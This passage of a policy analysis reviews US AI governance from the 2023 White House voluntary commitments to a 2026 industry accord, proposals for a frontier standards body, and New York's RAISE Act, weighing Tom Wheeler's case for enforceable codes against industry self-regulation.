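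The White House also refined the commitments. The July wording covered only models beyond the industry's frontier, so a company that stayed behind its rivals might never have had a model covered. For companies that signed in September, the commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. In 2024 the White House obtained separate commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties depending on the platforms they ran. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of tailoring. But nobody added deadlines or required progress reports for the 2023 commitments, although doing so would also have been quick.

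Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, seems to have had mixed feelings about the commitments. On July 25, Tech Brew (2023) reported that she expected little from them and saw the FTC as an effective regulator. Six days later, in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) defended them, while granting that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late". Both views are reasonable if the commitments matter mainly for how regulators and courts can use them later.

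The commitments could be used in a negligence lawsuit. A person who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that it failed to take reasonable care. If the leading companies have all said that outside testing before release is essential, a court could treat their statement as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even for a company that never signed. Wheeler and Levin describe something similar in medicine, where the American Medical Association sets standards and courts consider whether a doctor followed them.

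This would answer part of Wheeler's objection, because a promise with no penalty of its own could still help create a legal duty. It would work best for specific practices, since a judge would find it hard to tell whether a company had kept a promise to "empower" safety teams. A weak industry standard might even help a company in court by letting it argue that it had done everything its peers considered necessary. Lawsuits also normally come after someone has been hurt.

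### The Wheeler and Levin model

Wheeler and Levin see two basic problems with a voluntary code: it is only as good as its weakest participant, and nobody enforces it. They take the first point from cybersecurity, where one badly protected company can expose everyone connected to it. In AI, careful testing by one company does little good if another releases a dangerous model.

The wide range of scores in the 2025 study seems to support this, but the lowest-scoring companies were mostly not the ones building the most powerful models. The more serious gap is that some companies, such as Elon Musk's xAI, were not among the 16 signatories.

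Their alternative has three parts. The first is a supervised process that identifies problems and brings companies and civil society together to write standards, much like the enforceable codes Wheeler proposed in 2023. The second is a market that rewards companies for doing better than the minimum. The third is continuing oversight, with enough transparency for audits and with penalties for unacceptable behavior.

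This gives the industry a large role. Wheeler and Levin want policymakers to encourage "those who know the most to set standards" for what counts as harmful AI, which is close to what Eric Schmidt had said a year earlier. But Schmidt trusted the companies to set the boundaries, while Wheeler and Levin would have government supervise the work and punish violations. They again cite FINRA and NERC as precedents.

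The 2024 article says little about how the market would reward safer companies. Wheeler and his co-author were more concrete in their September 2023 essay, where they proposed that federal, state and local governments buy AI services only from companies that kept the White House commitments. They thought the Supreme Court would find it hard to interfere with the government's decisions as a customer. They also proposed that large institutional buyers set up a ratings agency to compare products on performance and on how well they protected the public.

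Government purchasing power gives companies an incentive, but someone has to decide which companies qualify. No company would have qualified at the end of 2024 if a government had required public evidence for all 30 of the study's indicators. A ratings agency could judge companies better if they had to open their records to it before selling to the government.

Cooperation on safety also puts competition at risk, since rivals who meet to discuss standards could agree on other things. Wheeler and Levin want the FTC and the Justice Department to say publicly that companies may work together on safety as long as they don't share prices or business plans. The two agencies issued a similar statement in 2014 about sharing information on cyberthreats. The new statement would deal with price-fixing, but large companies could also hurt a small rival by agreeing on an unnecessarily expensive safety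 test. The government supervisor would have to notice this and refuse to approve the test.

Wheeler and Levin don't say which agency would do the supervising. In 2023 Wheeler had wanted Congress to create a new agency, but Congress still hadn't done so.

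## The 2026 proposals for a standards body and a White House accord

In June 2026 AI executives argued for common rules at the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, in Evian, France. Sam Altman told the governments, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter" into separate national policies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies.

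Wheeler responded on July 1 in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He called the proposal "obviously self-serving" because the companies wanted one large market with one set of rules, though he considered that a legitimate business concern. He advised the G7 to accept the offer, provided that government and civil society helped write the standards and that the standards were enforceable. He wrote that voluntary compliance would make the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard".

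Wheeler responded more warmly to this proposal than to Altman's licensing plan, probably because a standards body is close to the enforceable codes he had wanted since 2023. A standards body can also revise its work without a new statute, which addresses his concern about writing detailed laws too early. In his February essay for Brookings, he warned that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today".

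### What the standards would cover

AI companies already cooperate on technical standards. Wheeler's examples are the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI models use outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which lets AI agents communicate. But a cloud company could follow both protocols and still refuse to rent computing power to a rival.

Wheeler wanted the new body to write behavioral standards as well. These would require companies that control models and computing power to let application developers connect to them, provide access to the computing that others need, and submit to audits of their conduct. He expected the companies to prefer a body limited to technical questions, which would solve their problem while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

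Safety testing falls partly on each side of this line, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen measures how a product works, while a duty to run the test and hold back a model that fails it governs how a company behaves. Wheeler's examples in the July essay are mostly about competition. In effect, he was asking governments to answer the companies' request for uniform rules by demanding that they open their infrastructure to rivals. The companies might well refuse, and governments would then need a way to compel them.

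### Precedents from banking

Wheeler looked to two international bodies that set standards for finance as models for enforcement. The G7 established the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Wheeler wrote that neither body's standards were voluntary in practice. FATF could blacklist those who didn't comply, and national regulators enforced Basel III, the capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

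Wheeler wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee after 2008. The central bank governors of a larger group, the G10, set it up in 1974. The mistake doesn't affect his point about enforcement.

In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, also recommended that model for AI. Wagman called the system "far from perfect" but wrote that it changed behavior on a large scale without a treaty that would have taken decades to ratify. It did so by giving duties to both governments and private companies, across a coalition wide enough to make evasion costly. Wagman is assessing a system she helped design, though she has long experience of how it works.

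Both bodies are better precedents for enforcing standards than for writing them jointly with companies. Their members are public authorities. Banks lobby them and comment on drafts but don't vote on the rules.

The penalties would also be hard to copy. The threat of FATF's blacklist works because foreign banks become wary of doing business in listed countries. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and a US-led body is unlikely to blacklist the United States. Basel III depends on national regulators with power over each bank. The United States has no AI agency with comparable power, so Wheeler's international plan would still need the agency that Congress hasn't created.

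Wheeler had called for that agency again in March, with Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they wrote that the policy framework the White House had released on March 20 listed AI's harms but ignored the few companies whose decisions produced them. "Power does not regulate itself," they concluded. They wanted enforceable obligations, remedies for violations and "an expert federal agency" to set expectations for companies' behavior.

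They also mocked the framework for its "Congress should" bromides, a slightly odd complaint since only Congress can create the agency they want. Their better objection is that the framework included little about what the companies themselves would have to answer for.

### How different is Google's plan?

Google published its own proposal on June 25. Kent Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, suggested in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that an independent organization with industry backing and federal oversight cover the most advanced models. The organization would set safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits". Google preferred adapting existing laws for widely used AI applications.

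Wheeler had already cited FINRA, a similar body in finance, as a model. Google and Wheeler favor a similar basic structure, with industry expertise under a federal supervisor.

They differ on whether audits should be voluntary. Suppose one company submits its new model to a two-month audit, while a rival skips the audit and releases its model at once. Under Google's plan, the organization could verify the first company's audit but would have nothing to verify at the second, and the careful company would have lost two months to its rival.

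Mark Thomas addressed this problem in an April 2026 article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He described AI risk as a collective action problem, in which companies need a way to hold each other to the same rules. His solution was also a supervised self-regulatory organization, but one whose rules would bind its industry. He noted that financial regulators have used such bodies for nearly a century.

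FINRA is much tougher than Google's proposal. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to be a member, and FINRA can fine it or expel it, which can put it out of that business. This is awkward for Wheeler too. In 2023 he rejected licensing as the main tool for AI, but FINRA is one of his favorite precedents. Its compulsory membership works a lot like a license, and much of its force comes from the power to shut a company out.

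Even if Google made its audits compulsory, it and Wheeler would still disagree substantially about what the organization should do. Google's version would deal with the safety of the most advanced models. Wheeler's would also require companies such as Google to give rivals fair access to models and computing, and would include civil society in writing its rules.

Hassabis published a fuller framework for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" on July 14, and Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to review a version of it. A Lawfare podcast raised the question of whether America's allies would accept an American, industry-funded body as an international standard-setter. Wheeler's conditions would ease the concern about industry funding by giving other governments and outside groups a say. They would do less to address the concern about American leadership, which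 was part of the offer he advised the G7 to accept.

### The accord of September 29

The White House chose a looser arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised "robust internal controls". An "independent external auditor" would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of the company's board would review the internal and external auditors' reports.

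Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He said a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. Under the accord's text, the steps could also become law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more cautious at the White House that day, saying that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

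Only three weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked for something stronger. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pushing for "mandatory national AI safety requirements" based on what models could do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. This was a change from Altman's 2025 testimony, in which he called prior approval disastrous, although mandatory requirements need not include approval before release. A company can consistently sign a voluntary accord and ask for a law, but the accord lets it say it has acted while there is still no law.

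In a September essay, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argued that industry promises were insufficient and stressed that AI labs need to make decisions in the public interest. The following month, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), he objected that the accord left AI companies free to define "the scope and scale of their own oversight".

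Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, went further and called Big Tech's efforts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wanted Congress to help regulate AI.

### What the December deadlines changed

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed them:

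- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting added "heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

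The new dates improve on the commitments of 2023, but the accord is also narrower:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Six |
| Subject | Eight promises on safety, security and trust | Internal safety controls and checks on them |
| Verification | Nobody assigned to check compliance | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board |
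| Deadlines | None | December 31 and January 31, but none for finishing an audit |
| Penalties | None | None |

The auditor is the most useful addition. In 2025 Wang and colleagues often couldn't tell from public documents whether companies had kept their 2023 promises. An auditor with access to a company's records could find out. The dates also help, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired its auditor. A false answer would give the FTC a simpler deception case than a broken promise to "prioritize" research would.

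SpaceX's signature brings in xAI, which had stayed out of the earlier commitments. But Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, have not signed the accord, even though both run large cloud businesses that other AI companies depend on.

The timetable illustrates Wheeler's objection. Each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and the phrase "internal standards" suggests that each will write its own. If a company's standard covered only what a model does during training, the auditor could confirm that the company met it without examining what the model did for customers.

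Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their own auditors. However, the accounting rules come from outside the company, and since 2002 a board created by Congress has inspected the auditors of American public companies. An AI auditor would likewise be more credible if it had a common standard to audit against and somebody independent checked its work.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department body that works on AI safety, might do that job. But according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This is a problem for Wheeler's plan and for Google's, which both depend on federal supervision, because a supervisor that answers to the president's staff could go easy on a company the president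 likes.

### Are the promises really voluntary?

Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadlines. That is true of the accord itself, but the administration has other ways to pressure companies.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The companies that signed the accord in September all knew about Anthropic's forced withdrawal. An October Lawfare article called the result of the government's actions a "de facto" licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, argued that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies for refusing its requests.

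Wheeler had threatened the wireless carriers in 2013 too, but they knew exactly what he wanted, and a rule from the FCC would have applied to all of them. An export control aimed at one company can stop a dangerous release quickly, which Wheeler's codes could not do. But it doesn't set a standard for the other companies to meet, and it may depend more on a company's relations with the White House than on the safety of its models.

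Some people defend self-regulation even without such pressure. An article in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, said it offered "the best prospect for sensible measures". The article compared today's fears about AI with earlier fears about the railroads, quoting a writer who complained in 1881 that industry had "outgrown the forces of our government". It also cited a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan for AI.

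The railroads are a risky example for this argument. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 in response to complaints like that one, because the railroads' own arrangements had not satisfied the farmers and merchants who depended on them. The commission later became a standard example of regulatory capture, so the history doesn't support Wheeler's position much either.

Speed is a better argument for the accord, as it was for the 2023 commitments. The companies agreed to their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing. Lawmakers can also learn from an accord which controls are practical before making them compulsory, but only if someone outside the companies sees the results. The audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board, and a board has a strong incentive to withhold an embarrassing report.

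### Would a law be enough?

Wheeler's second condition for the G7 was enforceability, which a New York law will soon test. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline. It will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

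The maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or less than one day's sales, for a company just above the threshold, and 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The expected cost is lower still if the violation might go undetected. If a company expected the state to catch one violation in four, a first violation would cost it no more than $250,000 on average, which could easily be less than the cost of delaying a major model by a week.

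The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a company that has decided to take a risk. The law could still have other effects. A company's lawyers treat a legal duty differently from a promise, and an incident report gives the state information it would otherwise have to discover. A published framework can help employees, investors and people who sue the company show that it broke its own rules. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying, which answers much of Wheeler's complaint about regulatory moats.

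But Wheeler's objection to the accord also applies here to some extent. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will manage its risks. If the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, the company still defines much of its own oversight, and the state enforces what the company wrote.

A larger fine would fix only part of this. A penalty of 2 percent of revenue would cost the $10 billion company $200 million, enough to outweigh the cost of many delays, but it would still come after the violation. Wheeler made a similar complaint about competition law in September, when he and Baer argued in *Too little, too late* that slow antitrust enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. For the most dangerous models, the same reasoning favors a regulator that can stop a release, as Altman once proposed.
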